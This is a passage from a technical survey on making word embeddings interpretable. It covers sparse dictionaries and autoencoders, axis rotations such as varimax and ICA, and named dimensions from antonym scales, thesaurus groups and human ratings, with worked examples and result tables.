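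With these items, the vector of a word reads like an equation. Leaving out the grammatical items and the smaller weights,

carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms

The full vectors have about 20 active dimensions on average. Some entries don't make sense. For example, the vector for *autistic* includes *preschool* and *epilepsy*, but also −0.25 times *papal*.

In an intrusion test, people found 31% of the intruders for fastText, 77% for sparse overcomplete vectors and 80% for the new vectors. The last two scores are too close to separate reliably, so a ready-made dictionary seems no harder to interpret than a learned one. Showing the judges the name of the dimension raised accuracy slightly, from 80% to 84%, a gain that is only just statistically significant (p = .040). For example, one list was *beetle*, *insect*, *devote*, *bee* and *ants*, with the hint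 *ant*.

The dimension names also make a classifier easier to inspect. In one that judged film reviews, the dimensions named *dreadful* and *horrible* had the strongest negative weights, and *fabulous* had the strongest positive one. A review can score on the *dreadful* dimension without containing that word.

Xia and Zhu go further and let every word in the vocabulary serve as a dictionary item. If X contains all the dense vectors as columns, they look for a table C with

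X ≈ XC

where no value in C is negative and the diagonal is zero. The zero diagonal prevents the program from explaining each word by itself. Each column of C is one word's new vector, with a weight for every other word. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, C would have 225 million cells.

This model had a slightly higher DistRatio than SPINE, both starting from GloVe (1.27 compared with 1.25) and starting from word2vec (1.34 compared with 1.28). Xia and Zhu did not test the model on people, and DistRatio may favour sparse vectors. Starting from GloVe, the model raised accuracy on question types from 82.8% to 90.3% but lowered it on noun phrases from 73.3% to 68.7%.

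### Matching dimensions to concepts

A database can also supply names for the dimensions after the dictionary is complete. Balogh and colleagues turned GloVe vectors into sparse ones with 1,000 dimensions and compared each dimension with the concepts in ConceptNet. For every dimension and concept, they counted the words that were active on the dimension and linked to the concept in ConceptNet. They converted the counts into normalised PMI and labelled each dimension with the concept that had the highest value.

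Some labels fit very well. A dimension with the top words *maize*, *crops*, *wheat* and *grain* got the labels *farm* and *farmer*. Other labels are wrong in an understandable way. The dimension with *porgy*, *tchaikovsky*, *bluebeard*, *falstaff* and *ariadne* got the label *Greek mythology*, but the words relate to opera. One dimension had no recognisable theme, with top words such as *contiguity*, *plume*, *maghreb* and *snowboarder*.

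As a second check, Balogh and colleagues measured how many links in ConceptNet separate a dimension's top ten words from each other. They did the same for ten random words with a value of zero in that dimension. The top words were closer together in 66% to 73% of dimensions, depending on how they built the dictionary. Unrelated top words would be closer about half the time, so this is clear but fairly modest evidence of shared meaning. ConceptNet is incomplete and noisy, which probably lowers the figure.

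### From word vectors to language models

Researchers now use larger sparse autoencoders to study the internal activations of language models, which are the vectors a model computes for each token as it processes text. As in SPINE, a wide middle layer contains the features, and training leaves only a few of them active at a time.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such features as vectors for whole texts. They run a text through Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and pass the activations from one layer to an autoencoder with 65,536 features. For each feature, they keep its highest value on any token. Another language model names each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

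They compared these vectors with dense text embeddings in two kinds of task. The first was to group 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Dense embeddings grouped them by content, such as money, time or counting objects, and telling an embedding model to focus on reasoning style made little difference. With the sparse vectors, they could keep only the 500 features whose names were closest to "step by step reasoning". The resulting groups included solutions that proceed with "First" and "Then", and solutions that give reasons with "so" and "since".

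To check the groups, a language model sorted the solutions using only a description of each group. It sorted 42% to 98% of them correctly when the groups came from the dense embeddings and 55% to 75% when they came from the sparse ones. The sparse vectors produced a new kind of grouping, but by this test it was no more clear-cut.

The second task was to search for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a text about loops, while the sparse vectors returned a text that kept repeating itself. Across six collections, the sparse vectors generally matched or beat the dense embeddings, and they did best on texts similar to those used to train the autoencoder. Combining both kinds of vector worked better than any single method.

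These sparse vectors are less suitable for measuring general similarity. If an autoencoder has learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, small differences between sad texts can outweigh the difference between sadness and surprise. Neither the sparse vectors nor general-purpose dense embeddings produced groups that matched the labels on collections of tweets labelled by sentiment and emotion.

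Jiang and colleagues also note that sparse vectors take more computation than dense embeddings. The sparse vectors can still save money compared with having a language model read everything. In comparisons of several models' answers, using a language model alone cost two to eight times as much.

### Different dictionaries, different features

The features may be partly an accident of the method. If the dictionary in the *chicken* example had no item for food, the best exact combination would be 1.6 times animals plus 0.8 times vehicles, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

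The choice of dictionary also matters with real vectors. Balogh and colleagues built three dictionaries of 1,000 items from the same GloVe vectors, and only 63 groups of concepts appeared as labels in all three.

Even with the same method and data, the sparse features depend on the random starting values. When Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice, the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. They propose their own model as a remedy, since its dictionary is always the vocabulary itself. That fixes the names of the dimensions, but the weights could still vary between runs. Xia and Zhu don't report a comparison of two runs of their model.

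Large autoencoders have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in runs with different random starts. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights were more stable than those that allow a fixed number of active features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

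In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one they found would appear in another run. The results are partly reassuring, because the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

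Groups of unstable features also covered nearly the same directions in each run, even though the individual features differed. This is a smaller version of the rotation problem, because two runs can produce the same plane but different axes within it. A feature that appears in several runs is therefore more reliable. The instability matters less for comparing texts if all the vectors come from one autoencoder, as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

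### What the rewriting loses

A few dictionary items can't reproduce a dense vector exactly. To see how much this matters, Templeton multiplied the sparse vectors by the dictionary to rebuild 300-dimensional ones. The rebuilt vectors contain only what the sparse vectors preserved. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Vectors | Active dimensions | Analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
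|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 300 | 88 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Sparse, light penalty | 127 | 50 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Rebuilt from these | 300 | 83 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Sparse, heavy penalty | 20 | 20 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Rebuilt from these | 300 | 33 | 83.0 | 75.8 |

With the light penalty, the rebuilt vectors lose only five points on analogies, so they keep most of the information. The sparse vectors lose another 33 points because the test compares them directly. Two similar words can have weights on different dictionary items, and the cosine does not account for how similar those items are. With the heavy penalty, most of the loss already appears in the rebuilt vectors, so the sparse vectors that are short enough to read, with 20 active dimensions, have also lost the most information.

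The classification scores confirm that longer vectors help simple classifiers. Such a classifier can compute anything from the sparse vectors that it can compute from the rebuilt ones. It can also give each of the roughly 3,000 items its own weight, which is why the sparse vectors score two to eight points higher. A good classification score therefore doesn't prove that the rewriting preserved everything.

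One remedy is to keep the dense vectors for comparing words and use the sparse ones only to explain them. Another is to train the autoencoder for the intended task. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* trained one only to reconstruct a search system's vectors, and later work on the same problem reported that searching with the autoencoder's features worked much worse than searching with the original vectors. For medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) adds a second objective that rewards the autoencoder for matching questions with relevant documents.

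Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that search can work well without such an objective. They trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the token vectors of existing search models. They then treated each feature as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula for word counts that, like TF-IDF, gives rare terms more weight. These are the average scores on 15 collections, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

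| Search model | Its own dense vectors | Sparse features with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The first two models normally compress a whole text into one vector, and the third keeps one vector per token. The features come from the token vectors before compression, which probably explains why they help Contriever but not GTE-ModernColBERT. The results are therefore consistent with the losses from rewriting a finished vector, and they show that a count-based formula can work well with features from a trained network. Ordinary BM25, which counts actual words, scored 0.419 on the same collections.

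### Names that come afterwards

Most of these methods produce features first and name them later, so a plausible name may be wrong or too narrow. When there are tens of thousands of features, a language model usually checks the names. In *Xetrieval* (2026), a model describes each feature of a search system from the texts that activate it most. Such a description may not fit texts that activate the feature only weakly.

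Jiang and colleagues instead show the model randomly selected phrases that activate the feature, along with phrases that don't. They still had to rename 200 features before using them to compare collections of text. Renaming all the features with new examples improved searches on similar texts, so a name also depends on which texts the model is shown.

Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort their features into three types. About a third responded to a particular word, a tenth to a narrow idea such as buying, and most of the rest to a broad topic. They reviewed 500 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them, but choosing between three types is much easier than naming a feature precisely.

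Even when dimensions are named in advance, the names still need to be checked against each dimension's top words. In Templeton's film review classifier, the dimension named *shall* had a surprisingly large positive weight. Its top words were *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, so it probably represents a formal, old-fashioned tone that is rare in angry reviews.

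## Can rotating the axes make a dense embedding interpretable?

A well-chosen rotation makes many more of the dimensions readable and leaves every similarity score unchanged. It therefore doesn't affect results on tests that rely only on those scores, such as similarity ratings and analogies. Word2vec and GloVe don't need unreadable axes to be accurate, because training stops at one of infinitely many equivalent rotations largely by chance. But a rotation can't shorten the vectors or give every meaning its own axis.

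Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, rotated 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They compared the results with the original vectors and with sparse overcomplete vectors of 3,000 dimensions:

| Test | Original | Rotated | Sparse overcomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.390 |
| Analogies, meaning | 66.8% | 66.8% | 64.0% |
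| Analogies, grammar | 65.2% | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| Film reviews | 74.1% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Question types | 92.0% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Sports news | 96.0% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Noun phrases | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Rotation can't change the scores on SimLex-999 and the analogies, because both tests use cosines, which rotation preserves. The other four tasks use classifiers, and some classifiers are sensitive to the axes. A random forest, for example, splits on one dimension at a time. Rotation changes the scores on these four tasks only slightly, raising some and lowering others.

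### Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists had the same problem long before word embeddings existed, because factor analysis compresses questionnaire answers into a few factors that are often hard to interpret at first. In an example that Park and colleagues reproduce, the statement "Engineering fascinates me" has values of 0.67 and 0.63 on two factors, and a question about thinking up solutions has 0.78 and −0.39. After rotation, the statement has 0.16 and 0.91, and the question has 0.86 and 0.16. The first factor now clearly represents problem solving, and the second represents interest in engineering.

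To find such a rotation, a program minimises a measure of complexity. With λᵢⱼ as the value of word i on dimension j, Park and colleagues use

f = (1 − κ) · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠l} λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ · Σⱼ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢⱼ² λₖⱼ²

The first term is small when each word has only a few large values, and the second is small when each dimension has large values for only a few words. κ sets the balance between them. The method is called quartimax when κ = 0 and varimax, the best-known version, when κ is 1 divided by the number of words.

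Here is the value of f with κ = 0 for the three words from the earlier example:

| Axes | dog | car | horse | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 8.0 |
| Turned by 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0.71, 2.12) | 20.5 |
| SVD | (1.79, 0.89) | (0.89, −1.79) | (2.24, 0) | 10.2 |
| Lowest f | (1.96, −0.38) | (0.38, 1.96) | (2.15, 0.60) | 5.6 |

The best axes are only 11° from the original ones. *Dog* and *horse* have high values on one axis and *car* has a high value on the other, so a person could again tell animals from vehicles.

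On the real vectors, Park and colleagues measured interpretability with a version of DistRatio instead of asking people. Varimax raised the score from 1.26 to 1.48 for skip-gram and from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. Parsimax, which uses a slightly larger κ, reached 1.60 for skip-gram, while κ = 1 brought almost no gain. The top words of one rotated dimension are *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, while those of a typical unrotated dimension are *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*.

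DistRatio is more reliable for comparing rotated and unrotated vectors than for comparing dense and sparse ones. A rotation doesn't change any distance between words, so the score can rise only because the dimensions have different top words and intruders. The comparison with sparse overcomplete vectors is less convincing because they scored 1.09, below the unrotated vectors, even though people in three separate experiments correctly identified more intruders in such vectors than in the originals.

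Park and colleagues also tried "oblique" rotations, which let the axes meet at angles other than 90°. Unlike strict rotations, these change the cosines. The SimLex-999 score rose from 0.374 to 0.422, but accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65.2% to 62.4%. The DistRatio scores were mostly lower than with strict rotations.

A result about Russian embeddings seems to contradict all this. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, scores dimension k by

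interp_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

which is high when similar words have similar values on it. Zobnin proves that no rotation can change the total over all dimensions. A rotation can only move interpretability from some dimensions to others, and SVD concentrates as much of it as possible in the first few.

The proof is correct, but the measure doesn't penalise an axis for mixing meanings. If we scale *dog*, *car* and *horse* to length 1, the animal axis scores 3.4 and the vehicle axis 1.6. The SVD axes score 4 and 1, for the same total of 5. The top-scoring axis points at *horse* and has positive values for all three words, so it is the least clear of the four. In the Russian models, the first SVD axes had recognisable themes, such as surnames, foreign words and fairy-tale characters, and stayed nearly the same after retraining. Later axes were about as strong as each other, so their directions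 were not stable.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was invented to separate mixed signals, such as several people talking at once in a recording. Applied to an embedding, it has three steps:

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting the average vector, so that every dimension has a mean of zero.
2. Whiten them, which means turning them to their SVD axes and rescaling each axis to a variance of 1.
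3. Rotate them until the values on each axis are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.

The last step works because mixing independent quantities brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. One measure of distance from a bell curve is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large when a few words have extreme values and most are near zero, as on a dimension about cooking. An equal mixture of two independent dimensions has half their excess kurtosis, and an equal mixture of 300 has 1/300 of it.

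Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found a median kurtosis of about 30 on the ICA axes of English fastText vectors. An equal mixture of 300 such axes would have a kurtosis of about 0.1, close to that of a bell curve. FastICA, the standard ICA program, uses a related measure instead of kurtosis.

Varimax has a similar justification. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that varimax can recover the underlying factors if they are independent and have the same kind of extreme values. But on whitened skip-gram vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues measured a DistRatio of 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for the SVD axes. The comparison is fair because the distances between words are the same in all three sets of axes.

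Whitening stretches some axes and shrinks others, which changes the cosines between vectors. In the same study, it lowered the average score from 0.62 to 0.54 on analogies and from 0.48 to 0.45 on similarity ratings. Musil and Mareček expected no change in other tasks because ICA is a linear transformation. That expectation is reasonable for classifiers that can adjust their weights, but not for tests that compare vectors directly.

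A simple way to avoid the loss is to use the whitened vectors only to find the rotation, then apply that rotation to the unwhitened vectors. This leaves all the scores unchanged. However, the published intrusion tests and DistRatio scores for ICA come from whitened vectors, so no one has measured exactly how readable the unwhitened ones are.

### How many components can people read?

In the intrusion test by Musil and Mareček, ICA raised people's success rate from 31% to 42%. These figures understate the improvement, because the test included both ends of every dimension and an ICA component is usually readable at only one end. For roughly 70% of the components, most of the words in which that component is stronger than any other have values on the same side of zero. The other components seem to contain mostly noise.

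If only one end of each component has a meaning, half of the lists will be unreadable. Musil and Mareček therefore put the maximum score at about 50%. Lucky guesses on the unreadable half would raise it to about 60%.

If people always find the intruder in a readable list and guess in all the others, the scores correspond to about 276 readable lists out of 1,024 for ICA and 140 for word2vec. If no ICA component has more than one readable end, 276 lists would mean that 54% of the 512 components are readable.

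GPT-3.5 found only 27% of the intruders on the SVD axes, far fewer than on the ICA axes and slightly fewer than on the original word2vec axes, so the choice of rotation matters. In a more limited test, GPT-4 found 51% of the intruders on the ICA axes, which by the same calculation would make about 78% of the components readable. The share that people can read is probably closer to the lower estimate, because a language model may recognise more of the groups than a person does. For example, one component collects the surnames of famous people called David, such as *Beckham*, *Letterman* and *Copperfield*, and another collects abbreviations for members of the US Congress, such as *R-Mich* and *D-Ohio*.

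Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with factor rotations. When one end of a dimension was clear, the other usually wasn't. Choosing the end with the larger values raised the DistRatio of parsimax from 1.60 to 2.44. In a few dimensions, the two ends are related, with *depend* and *rely* at one end and *on* and *upon* at the other.

### Reading words and similarity scores

If the axes are readable, a person can describe a word by the axes where its values are largest. In the skip-gram vectors that Yamagiwa and colleagues analysed, *ferrari* is high on the axes for cars and Italian things, and *kurosawa* is high on the axes for film and Japanese things. Musil and Mareček combined components by multiplying each word's values on them. The words with the highest products for the sound and animal components include *growl*, *barking*, *purr* and *bleating*.

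The axes can also explain a similarity score, much as the named columns of a count-based vector do. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) give the example of *ultraviolet* and *light*, whose whitened GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.485. On the ICA axes, one dimension about the spectrum contributes 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296, or 61% of the total. The next largest contribution, from a chemistry axis, is 0.030. On the SVD axes the cosine similarity is also 0.485, but no dimension contributes nearly as much.

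That still leaves almost 40% of the score spread over 299 other axes. A rotation doesn't turn small values into zeros, so every word remains active on every dimension. To see how much a short description would lose, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the largest numbers in each word's vector and set the rest to zero. These are the results for the unwhitened vectors, where an analogy counts as correct if the right word is among the top ten candidates:

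| Numbers kept per word | Analogies, original axes | Analogies, ICA axes | Ratings, original axes | Ratings, ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With ten numbers per word, about as many as a person can take in, the ICA axes preserve 81% of the score on ratings and 66% on analogies. The best factor rotations also score higher than the original axes, at 0.34 on ratings and 0.29 on analogies. A rotation therefore preserves the full score only if one keeps all 300 numbers.

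### Do the same axes come back?

If ICA finds real structure, it should find similar axes in different embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) applied ICA separately to fastText vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and matched the axes using translated words. The best matches had clear themes, such as first names, countries, plants, meals, and ships and the sea. Many axes also matched between fastText and BERT, and between fastText and models trained on images. The SVD axes matched poorly.

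"Nearly universal" is too strong a description of the axes. Using the matched axes to translate English words into five other languages gave the right word 19% of the time, compared with 85% for a mapping trained on translation pairs and about 1% for the SVD axes.

ICA had one advantage in this test. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers randomly rotated and stretched each embedding, while the accuracy of a method that looks for the best rotation between two languages fell from 85% to 19%. Whitening undoes the stretching but leaves the rotation undetermined, and the last step of ICA then chooses it.

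Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested whether the axes are stable even within one language. ICA starts from random values, so they ran it ten times on each embedding and grouped the components that recurred. Of 300 components, only 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese were highly reproducible. There were 26 groups of matching components that covered all three languages. The published matches include fishing, religion, film, mathematics and war. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether matched axes meant the same thing, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.36.

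Anyone drawing conclusions from an ICA axis should therefore check that it appears in several runs, as they should with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### More meanings than axes

Rotating a 300-dimensional embedding still gives only 300 axes, while sparse coding can use a dictionary of 3,000 entries. After rotation, several meanings must therefore share an axis, or one meaning must spread over several axes. In the GloVe example, the strongest axes for *light* concern the spectrum, function words and boxing. Boxing presumably appears because of weight classes such as light heavyweight, but none of the word's five strongest axes seems to represent low weight in general.

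The components found by independent component analysis also aren't fully independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) multiplied the squared values on two whitened axes and averaged the products over all words. The average is 1 for independent axes, but 2.3 for an axis about DNA and one about acids, because words such as *ribose* are high on both. Axes that overlap are mostly related in meaning, so the overlap helps to group them, but a person can't treat each axis as a separate fact about a word.

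The same limit applies to language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to internal activations and token embeddings from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5. The usual procedure gave acceptable results for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 and tolerating a few unstable components raised this to 10. On a benchmark that tests how well a few features can detect a concept, ICA was competitive with published sparse autoencoders and took much less compute. Liu and Han still recommend it as a first look rather than a replacement for sparse autoencoders, since a large dictionary can separate more features.

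The axes that ICA finds have no names. Researchers usually label an axis with its top words, so Li and colleagues call one *sum cosine ray*, and readers have to work out that it means mathematics. The order of the axes is also arbitrary. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) rearranges them so that neighbouring axes have related meanings, which makes a long list easier to browse.

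## Can people name the dimensions in advance?

People can also name the dimensions in advance, as in ESA. For learned vectors, researchers have taken the names from pairs of opposites, thesaurus categories, features that people have rated, and yes/no questions. The resulting vectors often score close to the originals on similarity tests, but a name chosen in advance doesn't always describe what its dimension contains.

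### Scales between opposites

Psychologists have long used semantic differentials, scales between two opposites, to measure what a word suggests to people. A person might place *love* at one of seven points between *rivalry* and *friendship*. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) places word vectors on such scales without asking anyone to rate the words.

The direction of a scale is the difference between the vectors of its two ends, such as *hot* minus *cold*. Let D be a table with one direction per row, and w a word's original vector. The new vector e, which holds the word's position on every scale, should satisfy

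Dᵀe = w

So if we multiply each direction by the word's position on that scale and add up the results, we should get the original vector back. The solution is

e = (Dᵀ)⁺w

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse. If there is no exact solution, the pseudoinverse gives the closest approximation. If there are many, it gives the shortest one.

Suppose a space has two dimensions. The direction from *cold* to *hot* is (2, 0), the direction from *soft* to *hard* is (1, 1), and *Alaska* is at (−3, 1). Then

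−2 · (2, 0) + 1 · (1, 1) = (−3, 1)

so *Alaska* gets −2 on the first scale, towards *cold*, and 1 on the second, towards *hard*. If soft–hard were the only scale, the closest approximation would be −1, and *Alaska* would count as soft. A word's position on one scale therefore depends on which other scales are on the list.

Mathew and colleagues used about 1,468 pairs of antonyms and ready-made 300-dimensional vectors:

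| Test | word2vec | with POLAR | GloVe | with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.783 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| WordSim353, relatedness | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Analogies | 74.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Film reviews | 81.6% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.8% |

The POLAR paper concludes that its method adds interpretability "without compromising performance". That conclusion holds better for GloVe, which improves on seven of nine sets of ratings, than for word2vec, which gets worse on eight.

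Some algebra shows why the scores can change in either direction. When there are enough scales to reproduce every vector exactly, the dot product of two new vectors is

e₁·e₂ = w₁ᵀ (DᵀD)⁻¹ w₂

Directions in which the antonyms differ a lot now get less weight. This resembles the eigenvalue weighting that improved SVD vectors, and may be why GloVe benefits. The formula doesn't use the names. Any other list of word pairs with the same DᵀD would give the same similarities, so good scores are no evidence that the names fit, just as ESA's scores were no evidence that its article titles did.

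POLAR fails when the number of scales is close to the number of original dimensions. If two directions are almost parallel, such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), reaching (0, 1) requires −100 times the first plus 100 times the second. Mathew and colleagues left results for close to 300 scales out of their plots for this reason. With far more scales than dimensions, the pseudoinverse can avoid such extreme values.

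"The POLAR Framework" tested the names by showing three annotators ten scales for each of 100 random words. Five were POLAR's top five, the scales where the word had its most extreme values, and the other five came from the bottom half. The annotators picked the five that described the word best. Their most popular choice was one of POLAR's top five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. All five choices matched for 9% of the words, compared with less than 1% by chance.

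The annotators agreed on an average of 2.4 scales per word, but the paper doesn't specify how this was calculated. If it counts the scales that all three picked, it is about twice what guessing would give (1.25). If it is an average over pairs of annotators, it is no better than guessing (2.5).

The published examples are mixed in quality. The top scales for *phone* include mobile–stationary and ear–eye, but also fix–science, which are not really opposites. For *unlock*, the annotators preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness, while POLAR's top five included foolish–intelligent and curve–square.

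### Rotating one property onto one axis

Someone who cares about a single property doesn't need to name every dimension. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016) introduced *Densifier*, which rotates the axes so that one of them, or a small group, captures a labelled property such as positive or negative sentiment. Like any rotation, this preserves the similarities between word vectors.

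The program looks for a direction q of length 1 along which words with different labels are far apart and words with the same label are close together. Densifier finds it by gradual training. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, squared the distances, which allows an exact solution that they call DensRay. The quantity to maximise becomes qᵀAq, with

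A = α · Σ_different (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ − β · Σ_same (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ

The sums are over pairs of labelled words, and α and β weight the sums relative to each other. The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. The other eigenvectors are the remaining axes.

Take *dog* (2, 0) and *horse* (2, 1) as animals and *car* (0, 2) as a vehicle. There are two pairs with different labels and one with the same label, so α = 1/2 and β = 1 turn both sums into averages. Then

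A = [ 4, −3 ; −3, 1.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 6 and −0.5, and the eigenvector for 6 is q = (0.83, −0.55). On this axis *dog* has the value 1.66, *horse* 1.11 and *car* −1.11, so zero separates the animals from the vehicle. (DensRay first scales all vectors to length 1, which this example skips.)

Dufter and Schütze used the value on the new axis to predict the sentiment or concreteness of words not used in training. Over eight tests in five languages, the average rank correlation was 0.581 for DensRay and 0.580 for Densifier. A standard linear classifier, whose decision rule also defines a direction, reached 0.618. However, DensRay needs no tuning and avoids the training failures that Densifier sometimes has.

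Once a property has its own axis, deleting the axis removes at least part of that property. Dufter and Schütze deleted a gender axis and measured the cosine similarity of occupation names to *man* and *woman*. Before the deletion, *registered nurse* had a similarity of 0.33 to *woman* and 0.12 to *man*. Deleting the axis reduced the largest gap in favour of *woman* from 0.23 (for *actress*) to 0.11 (for *lawyer*), and the largest gap in favour of *man* from 0.18 to 0.08.

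The deletion roughly halves the largest gaps, but it also affects words like *actress*, where gender is part of the meaning. The check was qualitative. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier criticism that debiasing methods remove bias only superficially. Information about gender can remain in the other dimensions, which are still unnamed.

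### Training towards a thesaurus

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, give every dimension a name before training starts. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as *warfare*, *food* and *teaching*, and assigned one to each dimension of a GloVe model. Training then minimises, over all pairs of a word w and a context c,

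Σ f(w,c) · [ ( w·c + b_w + b_c − log #(w,c) )² + k · ( Σ_l g(w_l) + Σ_m g(c_m) ) ]

The squared part and the weight f come from ordinary GloVe. The sum over l covers only the dimensions whose group contains the word w, and the sum over m does the same for c. A word that belongs to no group has no extra term. The function g is a penalty for low values:

g(x) = ½ · e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

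Suppose *battle* belongs to the *warfare* group. Raising its value on the group's dimension from −1 to 0 reduces the penalty from 3.69 to 0.5, while raising it from 1 to 2 only reduces the penalty from 0.09 to 0.05. The penalty therefore affects low values strongly and has little effect on high ones.

Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words belong to a group, so the new term acts directly on about 33,000 of some 90 million numbers. Words outside a group can also get high values on its dimension because they occur in similar contexts to the group's words, as *insurgency* and *mujahideen* do on the *warfare* dimension. Unrelated words can get high values too. The *taste* group contains *polish*, and the top words on its dimension include *Kraków* and *Warsaw* because the program ignores capital letters and so treats *polish* and *Polish* as the same word.

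The next table compares ordinary GloVe with the new method at k = 0.1. The last column shows a simpler alternative, in which each dimension is the dot product of a trained GloVe vector with the average vector of a Roget group. The interpretability score is a version of the SEMCAT score.

| Measure | GloVe | Trained with groups | Dot products with group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 29.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
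| Similarity, average of 13 sets | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.252 |
| Analogies, meaning | 78.9% | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Analogies, grammar | 64.1% | 63.5% | 19.7% |

Named dimensions therefore don't have to damage the vectors, though producing them carelessly does. The training method probably does so little damage because rotating GloVe's vectors doesn't affect how well they meet its objective, so the extra term can mostly select among equally good solutions. Accuracy on film reviews also rose to 78.3%, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper reports 72.6% for ordinary GloVe in one table and 77.3% in another.

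Şenel and colleagues varied the weight k from 0.02 to 0.4. Interpretability rises with k, but only slightly after 0.1 and not at all after about 0.3, because the score depends only on the order of the words and the group's words are already at the top. Similarity scores rise slowly on average. Accuracy hardly changes on analogies about meaning but falls on grammatical ones.

Five people also took an intrusion test with one list of five words for every dimension of both models. They found the intruder in 78 to 97 of the 300 lists from GloVe, an average of 28%, and in 170 to 242 of the lists from the new model, an average of 71%. Guessing would find about 60 per model, or 20%. The participants didn't see the names, so the test shows that most dimensions are coherent but not that each one matches its category.

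The 2022 version, called BiImp, works with skip-gram and assigns a different concept to each end of a dimension, so it can encode twice as many concepts. The two concepts can be opposites, as in POLAR, but pairs of unrelated concepts gave more interpretable vectors and better results on other tasks.

### Predicting human ratings

Names for the dimensions can also come from psychology, where researchers ask people to describe or rate words. In one collection, 18 people mentioned that a car has four wheels and 9 mentioned that it is fast. Such descriptions are easy to read but slow to gather, so they cover only hundreds of words, mostly concrete nouns.

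Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, use learned vectors to predict human ratings. Their features come from Jeffrey Binder and colleagues, who chose them to reflect the different ways the brain processes information and had people rate how relevant each one is to a set of English words. A program learns to map a word's embedding to its ratings. In the simplest form of such a mapping, each predicted rating is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers:

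rating_j = m_j · w + b_j

where m_j and b_j are learned from the rated words. The program can then predict the ratings of words that nobody has rated. A rotation of the embedding makes no difference, because the program can rotate m_j in the same way.

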